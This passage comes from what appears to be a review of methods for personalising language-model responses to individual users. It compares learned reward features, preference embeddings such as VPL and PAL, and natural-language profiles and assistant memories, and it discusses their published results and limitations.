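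An ordinary reward model did worse, and refitting its final layer to each new user didn't help. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between users miss the differences between them. That may be right, but ten examples are also few for fitting a whole final layer. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, language models from Google and OpenAI, saw the same ten examples in their prompts and did no better than chance. Both date from 2024, and newer models might do better. The test is also an unrealistic one for a language model, since few real people choose answers by how many adverbs they contain. Because the simulated users added up 13 likes and dislikes, the test also assumes the weighted sum that the method relies on.

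Two further tests are less artificial. In one, the adapted model picked the best of up to 40 responses written by other language models. Its picks suited the simulated users better than an ordinary reward model's, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. In the other, existing reward models trained on human choices served as the users. Learned features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, though only on examples where at least three of these reward models disagreed with the majority. Barreto and colleagues also followed the protocol of Poddar and colleagues, who represent users with an embedding, to compare the two methods on users already in the training data. The methods performed about equally, at 61.61% and 61.49%.

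Bose and colleagues report the most striking results, but these are disputed because Eldagla and colleagues report that a bug in the data preparation affected all the accuracies given here. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues trained on 643 people and adapted to another 643, with fewer than four choices from each on average. They report 71.0% accuracy on the new people, compared with 61.0% for a single shared reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 20 annotators for training and 20 new ones, they report 66.7% against 64.3%. On 1,000 new simulated users with very diverse tastes and nine choices each, they report 93.3% against 86.4%. Even without a bug, the simulated test would have favoured the method, because each user was a non-negative mixture of ten reward models' scores, which is the kind of user the method assumes.

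Of the three groups, only Shenfeld and colleagues tested personalised answers on people. They learned features from 84 simulated users, each with two of 14 traits, such as preferring concise or formal answers. Twenty-eight volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, then judged 30 pairs of answers each. The first 15 judgements set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer compared an answer from GPT-4o with a revision of it. To produce the revision, the system wrote many versions with random traits and kept the one that scored best under the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

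This is encouraging for features that came entirely from simulated users. Some volunteers nearly always preferred the revised answer, while others were close to indifferent. But no volunteer saw revisions chosen with another person's weights, so we can't tell how much of the 67% came from personalisation and how much from traits that most of these volunteers liked.

The number of features matters too. With 40 answers from each simulated user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six features.

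### Two opposed users and one feature

The rule about negative weights can decide whether the model works at all. Suppose the model has a single feature, which is 1 for a short answer about eggs and 0 for a long one. Ines prefers the short answer and her neighbour prefers the long one. If weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the single weight must be 1, so the model predicts that both people favour the short answer and is wrong about the neighbour. Letting the weights sum to any value barely helps, because the neighbour's best non-negative weight is 0, which gives each answer a 50% chance. With signed weights, Ines can have +2 and her neighbour −2, and the model gives each of them an 88% chance of choosing the answer they prefer.

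Eldagla and colleagues compared non-negative and signed weights on simulated users with opposed tastes. With one feature, the non-negative version scored 50.9%, close to guessing, and the signed version scored 89.0%. Adding a second feature raised the non-negative version to 88.8%. The second feature can be the reverse of the first. If the two directions are v and −v, with weights a and 1 − a, the user's overall direction is (2a − 1)v, which runs from −v to v as a goes from 0 to 1. Training can make v as long as needed, so the bounded weights don't limit how strong a preference the model can represent.

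The same method works with more features. If users differ along two signed directions, each user is a point on a plane. A large enough triangle encloses all the points, and every point inside it is a mixture of the three corners, with non-negative weights that sum to one. So three features with non-negative weights can represent every user that two features with signed weights can, and in general one extra feature is enough.

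The restriction reduces expressiveness only slightly once K is more than a few, and it helps when data are scarce. If every column of V rewards factual accuracy, no mixture of the columns can penalise it. With a signed model, four unrepresentative choices could produce an estimate that Ines dislikes accurate answers. But until the developer retrains V, the restricted model cannot represent a user who really does dislike something that every column rewards.

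### Features without fixed meanings

The mathematics doesn't support reading individual columns of V as discovered qualities that only lack names. Barreto and colleagues, however, suggest that each feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use, and that the weighted sum should make the features' contributions easier to interpret.

Suppose there are two learned features. Ines's weights are (3, 1), her neighbour's are (−1, 1), and a response scores (1, 2), so its reward is 5 for Ines and 1 for her neighbour. Now replace the two features with their sum and their difference, so that the response scores (3, −1). If Ines's weights become (2, 1) and her neighbour's become (0, −1), the rewards are still 5 and 1, and the rewards for every other response stay the same too. The neighbour cares about two features in the original description but only one in the new one, and none of his choices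 could show which description is right.

The general version takes one line. For any K × K table of numbers R that has an inverse,

(V R) · (R⁻¹ w_u) = V · w_u

Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both point out that replacing V by VR and every w_u by R⁻¹w_u leaves all the rewards, and so all the predictions, the same. Penalizing the size of the weights doesn't produce a unique solution, because rotating the features leaves the sizes unchanged. Requiring non-negative weights narrows the options but may still leave more than one. If the users cluster in the middle of the triangle, a slightly turned triangle would enclose them just as well.

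Choices can identify a user's overall direction, V · w_u, and the set of all directions that V can produce. They can therefore support claims about these quantities, such as that Ines's direction is closer to her sister's than to her neighbour's, but her weight of 3 on feature 1 means nothing on its own.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name their learned features. They found the main axes along which the features vary across responses, then asked GPT-4 to label each axis from the responses at its two ends. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits used to define the simulated users. Using the main axes removes the ambiguity from rotation, but stretching one feature and shrinking its weights to match would still change the axes without changing any prediction. The labels are therefore useful as a rough description of what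 the features cover, but they should not be read as the user's own criteria.

Ines's stored weights are usable only with the V they were fitted to. If the developer retrains the features, even on the same data, feature 1 may represent something quite different, and her old weights could then give her the opposite of what she wants. The developer therefore has to either keep her past choices and refit her weights to them, or ask her again.

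Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features, such as safety or factuality, alongside the learned ones. This would give some features fixed meanings, but it wouldn't fix the weights on them. Suppose Ines has a weight of 2 on safety and 1 on a learned feature. If retraining adds the safety score to that learned feature, her weight on safety falls to 1 and every reward stays the same. To make the original weight of 2 meaningful, the developer would have to stop the learned features from duplicating the hand-made ones.

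### How many users, and how different

Good features depend on the people in the training data as well as on the amount of data. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can differ from its error on the whole population. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the gap is at most proportional to

√( (W/n + B) / m )

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of choices from each, W is how much the error varies from one choice to the next for the same person, and B is how much the average error varies between people. More choices per person shrink only the W term. Suppose that W is 0.2 and B is 0.02. With 100 raters making 100 choices each, the expression is 0.0148, and unlimited choices from the same 100 people would only bring it down to 0.0141. Spreading the original 10,000 choices over 10,000 people gives 0.0047.

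Although the bound is smallest when every rater makes a single choice, datasets shouldn't be designed that way, because the bound holds for one given predictor and the features still have to be learned. If each rater has free signed weights and makes only one choice, almost any features can explain all the data, so the data can't be used to distinguish good features from bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also require users to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants rarely did, because they held their own conversations, so the researchers added about 110,000 choices simulated by GPT-4o. A good dataset would have many people, several choices from each, and overlapping questions.

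In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies how user diversity affects a system that learns both features and weights. In each round of Kang's model, a user arrives with a prompt, the system shows a few responses, the user picks one, and the system refits all the features and weights. Regret is the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked response isn't the user's true favourite. Kang proves that if users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however long the system runs. If they aren't, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class.

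If the learned features of a response are wrong by g, user u's score is wrong by w_u · g. An error orthogonal to a user's weights therefore never affects that user's choices. For users to be diverse enough, Kang requires the average of (w_u · g)² over users to stay above zero for every error that could change a recommendation. This holds if the users' weight vectors span all K dimensions. For example, if all users weight two features equally, their choices reveal only the sum of the two. Adding users with weights of (1, −1) also reveals the difference.

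The theorem's assumptions are strong. It assumes a fixed, finite set of users, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of K shared features, and these features must belong to the family that the learner searches. Choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two options. All parameters must stay within fixed limits, and small changes to them must make only small changes to the scores. Finally, each user's favourite response must beat every alternative by at least a fixed margin on almost every prompt. This last assumption is hard to believe for text, since changing one word in Ines's favourite answer about eggs would have to lower its reward by at least that margin. Kang defends it by arguing that tiny differences can reasonably be treated as ties, because annotators often disagree about close comparisons.

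The claim about what happens without diversity is also weaker than it looks. Kang's companion theorem, for a fixed dataset of past choices, makes the same assumptions but doesn't require diversity. Under it, expected regret shrinks exponentially as the data grow. A learner that kept showing users responses from the original model would collect the same kind of data, so its total regret would stay bounded too. Its regret therefore couldn't grow logarithmically, and it seems that the diversity condition can't fail under these assumptions. The reason is that if an error in the features doesn't affect any current user's scores, it doesn't affect their recommendations either.

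Diversity in the training data matters more for new users, whom the theorem doesn't cover. If everyone in the training data weights two features equally, the model can fit the data without separating them, and then no choice of weights can represent a new user who likes one and dislikes the other. Kang notes the similarity to research on transfer learning, where training tasks must be varied enough to help with later ones.

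Kang's experiments are simulations. In the main one, ten users with known weights on ten features made 400,000 choices in total, and regret levelled off well before the end. All the runs used a population designed to be diverse, so they don't show what happens without diversity. They also allowed about 40,000 choices per user, roughly ten thousand times as many as Bose and colleagues had for each person in PRISM.

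## The case for learned preference embeddings

### What a nonlinear network adds

A reward vector affects a score only by multiplying each feature by a weight. If Ines's weight on a feature doubles, that feature counts twice as much in every response to every prompt. A preference embedding, z, instead goes into a neural network with the prompt x and the response y, and the network computes the reward score r(x, y, z). Because the network is nonlinear, a change in z can make length count differently on medical questions without changing anything else.

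Suppose the training data contain three kinds of user: people who always want short answers, people who always want long ones, and people like Ines, who want short answers except on medical questions. A network could place all three on a line and store each person as one number. The table gives invented values for the long answer's reward minus the short answer's.

| User | z | Lead on everyday questions | Lead on medical questions |
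|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Ines | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Always long | +1 | +2 | +2 |

In this embedding, Ines is the user halfway between "always short" and "always long". With reward vectors, the halfway user scores short and long answers equally on both kinds of question, and so doesn't care about length.

A reward vector with separate learned features for everyday and medical length could also represent Ines. It could even represent someone with the opposite rule, who has no place on the line above. The main advantage of an embedding is therefore that it can pack the preferences that occur in a population into few numbers, without anyone having to work out in advance what those preferences are.

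### Inferring z from labelled pairs

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, infers z from pairs of responses that the user has labelled. Suppose Ines labels six pairs. A frozen language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers. A small network, the encoder, summarises each pair, combines the summaries, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of z. These describe a normal distribution over the embeddings that would fit her choices. The system draws one z from this distribution, joins it to the numbers for a new response, and passes both to a second network, which outputs the reward score. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns two such scores into a predicted choice.

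Both networks train together to minimise

average over z of [ −log sigmoid( r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z) ) ] + β · KL( q(z | D_u) ‖ p(z) )

D_u is the set of pairs user u has labelled, q is the encoder's distribution, and p is the prior, the distribution the system uses before it has any data about the user. The first term gets smaller as the model gives more probability to the user's actual choices. Training uses the prediction errors to adjust both the encoder and the reward network, so the encoder learns to extract whatever in one set of Ines's choices helps predict her other choices.

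The second term is a penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, each entry of z contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, as in the prior, and about 2.3 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from giving a user a distinctive z unless that improves the predictions. It also keeps the embeddings near the prior, which matters because Poddar and colleagues train the policy on values of z drawn from the prior. If a user's z were far outside that range, the policy would not have been trained on similar values.

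The number β sets the weight of the penalty. If a model can't distinguish Ines from her neighbour and gives each answer a 50% chance, the first term is ln 2, or about 0.69. Perfect use of z could reduce that term by at most 0.69 per choice, so with β = 1 a penalty of 2.3 would always outweigh the improvement. Poddar and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 on one of their language datasets and exactly 0 on the other. With β at 0 the prior has no influence, and training will usually shrink σ because random variation in z makes the predictions worse. That makes σ a poor guide to how uncertain the system should be about a user.

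To make the method work in practice, the researchers also paired each training choice with four or eight different samples of the same user's other choices, which they found essential for larger datasets. The scale of the rewards can't be inferred from choices and varied widely from one z to another, so when training policies, they replaced each outcome's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other sampled outcomes. This kept every reward between 0 and 1.

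What z can capture depends on how it enters the reward network. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), a later variant, gives a formula for choices between answers A and B in which the model computes an adjustment from z alone and adds it to the scores for picking A and picking B. That adjustment is the same whatever the two answers contain, so the formula as written could capture a habit of picking the first answer but not a preference for short answers.

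### Questions that reduce uncertainty

Advocates of VPL value the distribution over z because it can be used to choose the next question. Suppose Ines has labelled four pairs about cooking and travel and picked the short answer each time. In the example above, she could be at −1 or at 0. Another question about eggs would not help, because she has an 88% chance of picking the short answer at either value. If the two values are equally likely, a medical question yields about 0.47 of the one bit of information needed to tell them apart. If she picks the long answer, the probability that she is at 0 rises from 50% to 88%.

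Poddar and colleagues apply this idea to whole sets of questions, choosing the set whose answers would reveal most about z. In simulated robot tasks, the chosen questions worked as well as twice as many random ones. The search runs once for each trained model, and every new user then gets the same questions. This takes little computation, but later questions don't depend on Ines's earlier answers. The researchers suggest the approach could carry over to language models, but they tested it only on the robot tasks.

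### The original results

The 2024 experiments all used simulated users. In the robot tasks, users disagreed about things like where in the house a bowl belongs, and policies that took z as input succeeded far more often than policies trained on one shared reward. The researchers scaled one of these tasks to 100 users with different rankings of five locations.

They built two language datasets. In Pets, all users like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about dogs and cats. In UltraFeedback-P, each type of user judges responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, using scores from GPT-4. UltraFeedback-P has two versions, one with two types of user and one with four. The table gives pairwise accuracy for reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

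| Data | Shared reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The comparison puts the shared model at a disadvantage because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. In the two-type data, the types therefore disagree on every remaining pair, and a shared model can't do better than chance, for the same reason that it can't satisfy both Ines and her neighbour. The results show that z can separate users when a few clear types disagree sharply, but they don't measure how often real users disagree in that way.

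When all the data came from one type of user, VPL scored 77.2% and the shared model 77.0%, so VPL's added components did not hurt performance. VPL still outscored the shared model when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels given to its encoder at test time.

### Users as mixtures of prototypes

VPL has to learn an encoder for sets of choices, and it may need many users for that. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the encoder with a small number of prototypes, K, which all users share. It represents each user as a mixture of these prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For a new user, it fits only the K weights and keeps everything else fixed.

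In PAL-A, the first of PAL's two versions, each user has an ideal point, and a response scores higher the closer it is to that point after a network maps both into a common space. A response can therefore have too much of a quality as well as too little. The three answers in the earlier example scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for accuracy and warmth, and no weighted sum with non-negative weights could select the compromise, (0.4, 0.4). For a user whose ideal point is (0.5, 0.5), the compromise is by far the closest answer, so PAL-A ranks it first.

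In the second version, PAL-B, each prototype is a function g_k that turns the prompt into a direction, and f turns the response into a list of numbers. The reward is

f(y) · [ w_1 g_1(x) + … + w_K g_K(x) ] = w_1 [ f(y) · g_1(x) ] + … + w_K [ f(y) · g_K(x) ]

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of K learned scores. PAL-B is therefore mathematically a model with learned reward features and restricted weights, like that of Bose and colleagues, even though Chen and colleagues describe users by their place among prototypes. Only PAL-A, where a network transforms the space nonlinearly after the mixing, behaves like an embedding in the sense used here.

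In the best-known result, PAL-B reached 91.6% pairwise accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts for new users after ten choices from each, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. A rival method that gives every new user the same default embedding scored about 55%. These figures are less impressive than they look because the preferences in this dataset concern only length, with a majority of users preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL-B needs the ten choices only to identify which group a user belongs to. The rival method had no choices from the new users.

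Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a version of PAL-A with a linear network, the number of choices needed from each user grows with K rather than with D, the length of the response's embedding. That supports the idea of few-shot adaptation, since K can be 2 while D is in the hundreds or thousands. But the proof assumes that the number of users is at least of the order of D². When D is 1,000, D² is a million, which is more users than any of the preference datasets discussed so far has.

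Prototypes also limit whose preferences can be represented. If the two prototypes are "always short" and "always long", any mixture of them treats eggs and tablets alike, so no weights would be right for Ines, however many choices she made. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for people outside the range of the learned prototypes, and suggest that future versions keep learning new ones.

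### Embeddings as input to the language model

VPL and PAL learn rewards. Other methods give the embedding directly to the language model that writes the answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call theirs P-RLHF. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. P-RLHF adds a few more such lists for each user, which correspond to no actual words. In one version, the lists for user i are

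e_i = e_0 + o_i

Here e_0 is shared by all users and o_i is the user's own offset. The shared part can hold what nearly all users want, such as factual accuracy. Training adjusts e_0, the offsets and the language model together using a form of DPO, so there is no separate reward model. If the user has also written a description of her preferences, the model receives it as ordinary text alongside the embedding.

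Li and colleagues make the clearest case for embeddings. Users' choices may reflect preferences they can't put into words and qualities that developers didn't list. Ines might not know that she dislikes answers that open by praising her question, but if she regularly rejects them, her offset can change without anyone noticing the pattern. Li and colleagues report that P-RLHF beat both ordinary training and prompting on three tasks, one of which used real conversations from 1,500 people.

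P-RLHF has no offset for new users, so it gives them the default embedding, e_0. Chen and colleagues measured 55% with this embedding, no better than the 55.4% for a model trained without personalisation. On users it had trained on, P-RLHF scored 91%. VPL avoids this problem because its encoder can compute a z for a new user from a few labelled pairs, without further training.

*User-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a person's activity instead of her choices between responses. The data are long histories of films watched and places or products reviewed. An encoder first learns to predict the next item in a history, which needs no labels. Its output, one list of numbers per event, then feeds into the language model through cross-attention, which lets the model draw on the most relevant events as it processes the text. In one variant, each connection has a gate that starts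 at zero, so the history has no effect at first, and training opens the gate only as far as is useful.

The main attraction of a preference embedding is that the user's history no longer takes up space in the prompt. Ning and colleagues report speeds up to 78.1 times higher and results up to 16.33% better than when the history is written out as text. The speed comparison is with a long raw history, though, whereas a written profile of Ines might take three sentences. They tested the method on predicting the next item, naming a favourite genre and writing a review in the user's place. Ines's viewing history might help an agent recommend another film, but it probably contains very little about how long an answer she wants.

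### When the model stops using z

An embedding is useful only if the network's output depends on it, and training doesn't guarantee that. Kim and Kim (2026) report in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often suffers from posterior collapse, a failure also seen in other models with the same structure. The encoder gives every user practically the same distribution, and the reward network predicts choices without using z. Ines and her neighbour then get the same scores, as if the system had a single shared reward model.

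The reward network can predict many choices from the prompt and the responses alone, because some answers are better for nearly everyone. Early in training, z is mostly noise, so the network does better by relying on it less. But the encoder improves only through z's effect on the predictions. Once that effect is gone, only the penalty still depends on the encoder, and the penalty is lowest when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every user.

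Kim and Kim propose a test for collapse. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of Ines's labelled pairs creates an imaginary user with exactly the opposite choices. In a healthy model, the means in μ then change sign while the spread stays the same, but in a collapsed model the means stay the same too. On Pets, VPL passed this test with a language model of 3 billion parameters and failed it with one of 8 billion. Its accuracy on the same data fell from 99.7% with the smaller model to 75.3% with the larger one, so a stronger language model doesn't necessarily help.

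Another measure of collapse is the number of active units, the entries of z that vary noticeably from one user to another. On UltraFeedback-P with four types of user, VPL had no active units with either model at any of the three values of β tested. On the two-type data, VPL collapsed at the smallest β, 3 × 10⁻⁷, but not at the larger values. Lowering β to weaken the penalty therefore does not reliably prevent collapse, even though the penalty ultimately pulls the distributions together.

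These findings appear to conflict with the original results, where VPL beat the shared model on both versions of UltraFeedback-P. Different test pairs probably explain the conflict. The shared model scored about 62% on the two-type data in Kim and Kim's experiments but only about 50% in the original ones, which suggests that the later data contain more pairs on which the types agree. In that case, general quality would explain more of the choices, and z would improve predictions less. Real data are probably closer to the later version, since people agree about many answers.

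### Repairing the encoder

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), builds their test into training. A new loss term trains the encoder to reverse the means and keep the spread when the labels are swapped. A chain of transformations then reshapes the normal distribution into one that can have several peaks, which suits a user who might be either of two quite different types. Finally, z rescales and shifts the numbers for the response instead of just being placed beside them, so its influence can be strong for a user whose choices point clearly one way and weak for one whose choices don't.

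| Data | Language model | Shared reward model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 3 billion parameters | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two types | 8 billion parameters | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types | 3 billion parameters | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types | 8 billion parameters | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

SPL kept most entries of z active in every setting in the main comparison, so it does prevent collapse, at least on these data. Training it took under 2% more GPU time than training VPL. The gain in accuracy is between four and five points with four types of user but only about one point with two. The gain also shrinks when there are few labelled pairs per user, which is when few-shot adaptation is supposed to be most useful. With two to four pairs per user, SPL scored 58.1% on the four-type data, against 56.9% for the shared model.

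In the two-type rows, VPL's accuracy was practically the same as the shared model's, even though about 90% of its entries were active at the value of β used for this table. An embedding can differ between users without helping to predict what they choose. Comparing the predictions from a user's own z with those from a random z, as Kim and Kim also do, is therefore a better test than counting active entries. If Ines's choices are equally probable under both, the system hasn't personalised its predictions.

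The results don't clearly show which part of the remedy matters most. With the larger model on four types, the chain of transformations alone gave 59.1% accuracy. Adding either the swap term or the new way of using z raised that to about 62.1%, and adding both gave 62.2%. The new way of using z mattered more when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Without it, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. All of these users are simulated, and each follows one GPT-4 score, so their tastes are much simpler than Ines's.

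Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, also observed collapse in VPL, in simulated driving and robot tasks that were long or complex. They replace the nonlinear z with a linear method. They represent each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers, subtract the rejected list from the chosen one for every pair, and find the main directions in which these differences vary. For a new user, each direction and its opposite are weighted by how well they predict her choices, which in effect returns from an embedding to a reward vector. They report that the method predicts preferences more accurately than VPL, takes much less computation to train, and produces policies with competitive results.

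Kalra and colleagues overstate two of VPL's limitations. They object that VPL needs to know who the annotators are, but it only needs to know which preference pairs came from the same person. They also say it requires a fixed number of questions per user, but Poddar and colleagues varied the number from two to eight in their language data with four user types.

### Labelled pairs and a private code

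VPL still needs labelled pairs, which in the language experiments came from a fixed pool, much like a survey. An agent that works with Ines every day mostly sees other evidence, such as her deleting two paragraphs, asking a follow-up question or saying nothing. It could treat her edited text as the chosen response and its own draft as the rejected one. But an encoder trained on survey-style pairs, where both responses come from a language model, may interpret such a pair badly. Kim and Kim concede that labelling pairs can be a burden for users. Both they and Poddar and colleagues hope to extend their methods to ordinary conversation.

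Like weights over learned features, z works only with the network it was trained with, so the developer has to keep Ines's original choices. If the developer replaces VPL's reward network, a retrained encoder can compute a new z from those choices in a single pass. P-RLHF has no encoder for her choices, so a developer who replaces the language model has to train every user's offset again.

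## The case for natural-language profiles

Ines can state her whole rule in one sentence: "I want short answers, except on medical questions, where I want full detail." Adding that sentence to the prompt gives the agent a representation of her preferences without any reward scores, encoder or record of past choices. In the notation used so far, p_u is a string of words, and the user-conditioned policy is an ordinary language model that takes the string and the request as input.

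### What a sentence can hold

The main advantage of a profile is that it can state conditions and exceptions in a few words. A reward vector could represent Ines's preferences only if it had separate features for answer length on medical and everyday questions, and an embedding could do so only if its training data included people like her. In a profile, someone with the opposite rule can swap "short answers" and "full detail". Ines can also name the airline she refuses to fly, even though no developer has built a score for it.

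Language models have also already learned what the words in a profile mean. Suppose Ines asks whether she can eat grapefruit with her blood pressure tablets. The question mentions food, but a capable model will probably treat it as medical and answer in full, because it learned about drug interactions from general text. This doesn't require collecting choices about grapefruit from Ines or anyone else.

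A profile can also move from one model to another. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes text profiles of job seekers at LinkedIn and points out that, unlike embeddings, they stay usable when the company replaces the models that produce or read them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports that profiles written by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a few example choices attached, helped the stronger GPT-4o-mini predict users' choices.

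These advantages matter little if the profile is wrong. Ines can write it herself, a model can infer it from her behaviour, or a developer can train a model to write summaries that predict her choices.

### Instructions that users write

Even if Ines writes the sentence herself, the model still has to follow it, and in 2024 many models did this poorly. In early experiments for *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) found that open models, unlike commercial ones, couldn't adapt to new preferences in the system message (also called the system prompt). They suspected that developers had trained these models with the same generic message every time, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

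Their remedy was to train on many different system messages. They took about 66,000 requests from existing datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo write three sets of preferences for each. Every set covered style, the reader's background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. One request was for a Python function that finds the longer of two strings, and one of its sets asked for answers centred on code, for a reader who knows basic programming, with several variations and attention to ethics. GPT-4 Turbo turned each set into a system message and wrote a matching answer, which produced 197,000 examples. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on them and called the result Janus.

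On 921 new system messages, human judges either preferred Janus's answer to GPT-4's or rated both good 66.4% of the time. An automatic judge used scoring rubrics specific to each case, but Janus's scores fell only slightly when the researchers removed the system message, so the test seems to measure general quality more than adaptation to the user.

Another comparison better separates the effect of the tailored answers from that of the system messages. On a scale from 1 to 5, a version trained on generally helpful answers scored 3.88. Training on the tailored answers without their system messages raised this to 4.01, and including the messages raised it to 4.17. So a little over half of the gain came from including the preferences in the training data. Janus's answers were also longer on average than GPT-4 Turbo's because the training answers were long, and Ines's request for short answers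 would have to overcome that tendency.

Commercial assistants already let users save such instructions. Anthropic's early 2025 help page, *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features*, describes an account-wide setting where users tell the company's assistant, Claude, what preferences to consider when it responds. Ines could paste her sentence into that setting.

People also often describe themselves poorly, which is a harder problem. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes survey answers from three people in PRISM, who rated the importance of eight qualities from 0 to 100. One of them gave 100 to six qualities and at least 87 to the other two. That person's ratings barely help an agent when two qualities conflict, which is when it most needs guidance. Ryan and colleagues add that users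 often struggle to write prompts.

Self-descriptions still have some value. When Nam and colleagues gave a reward model the survey ratings, it predicted choices in new PRISM conversations about as well as a model given learned summaries. It seems best to treat what Ines writes as useful evidence, which may need revising in light of her later choices.

### Memories that assistants write

A user who never writes a profile may still get one, because assistants now write notes about their users. In a 2026 account of memory in ChatGPT, OpenAI explains that the original saved memories relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The system lost whatever it hadn't saved, and its notes went out of date, as the one about Singapore would by August. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that draws memories from the user's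 chat history.

Users can turn off either source. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats. Ines should therefore explicitly save an exception that comes up once a month.

Claude's memory works similarly. According to Anthropic, Claude saves memories by itself, and users can also tell it to "remember this". Each project has its own memory, so preferences can depend on context in a simple way. If Ines keeps her health questions in one project, its memory can record that she wants detail there, while her general memory records that she prefers brevity. The profile may also have deliberate gaps. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude saves some sensitive topics only if the user turns on a setting,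 and never stores others, such as immigration status.

In products like these, p_u is no longer one document. OpenAI lists a memory summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps as places where remembered information may appear. This can frustrate people who want exact rules. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they relied on saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change disruptive. The complaint is understandable, because "Prefers concise answers" would fairly summarize most of Ines's chats, but an agent following it would give her the wrong answer about her tablets.

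OpenAI reports that its newest memory system raised adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. That is a large improvement by the company's own measure, but the system still makes many errors.

### Learning from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, infer profiles from the edits people already make to an agent's drafts. Suppose Ines deletes two of the agent's three paragraphs about eggs. Their method, CIPHER, counts the fewest tokens (words or parts of words) that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the draft into her version. If the edit is large enough, a language model writes a short description of the preference that best explains it, such as "brief, one paragraph". CIPHER stores this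 description with a list of numbers that represents the context. If Ines changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it had used for the draft, since it evidently worked.

When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar past contexts, usually five, has the language model merge their descriptions into one, and adds the result to the prompt. The profile changes with the topic, so a question about pills should retrieve what the agent learned from earlier medical questions. The language model never changes. Gao and colleagues consider this a safety advantage, because fine-tuning a model for each user could undo the assurance gained from testing it before release.

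CIPHER was tested on writing summaries and emails, with 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 played a user who wanted a different style for each type of document. For example, it wanted news articles summarized as playful stories for young children and Wikipedia pages as bullet points. The agent wasn't told the type of each document. The table gives the total size of the user's edits, where lower is better.

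| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preferences given to the agent | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. The single description did worse on summaries than no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model firmly towards one style, so the summaries needed more editing whenever that style was wrong. Similarly, a profile containing only "wants short answers" could make Ines's medical answers worse than they would be with no profile.

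CIPHER still falls well short of the true preferences on summaries. One likely reason is that merging descriptions can mix up contexts. The simulated user wanted film reviews summarised as direct, concise questions and answers, but one late description was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The whimsy may have come from the learned descriptions for scientific abstracts, which also included it. Ines could have the same problem early on. If she has asked only one medical question, four of the five retrieved descriptions must come from other topics, and the merged text could easily lose her exception.

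Gao and colleagues also had three people edit some of the summaries, but told them which preferences to follow. The experiments therefore don't show how well CIPHER would interpret edits from people who have their own, less tidy preferences and also correct factual mistakes.

### Guessing the reasons behind choices

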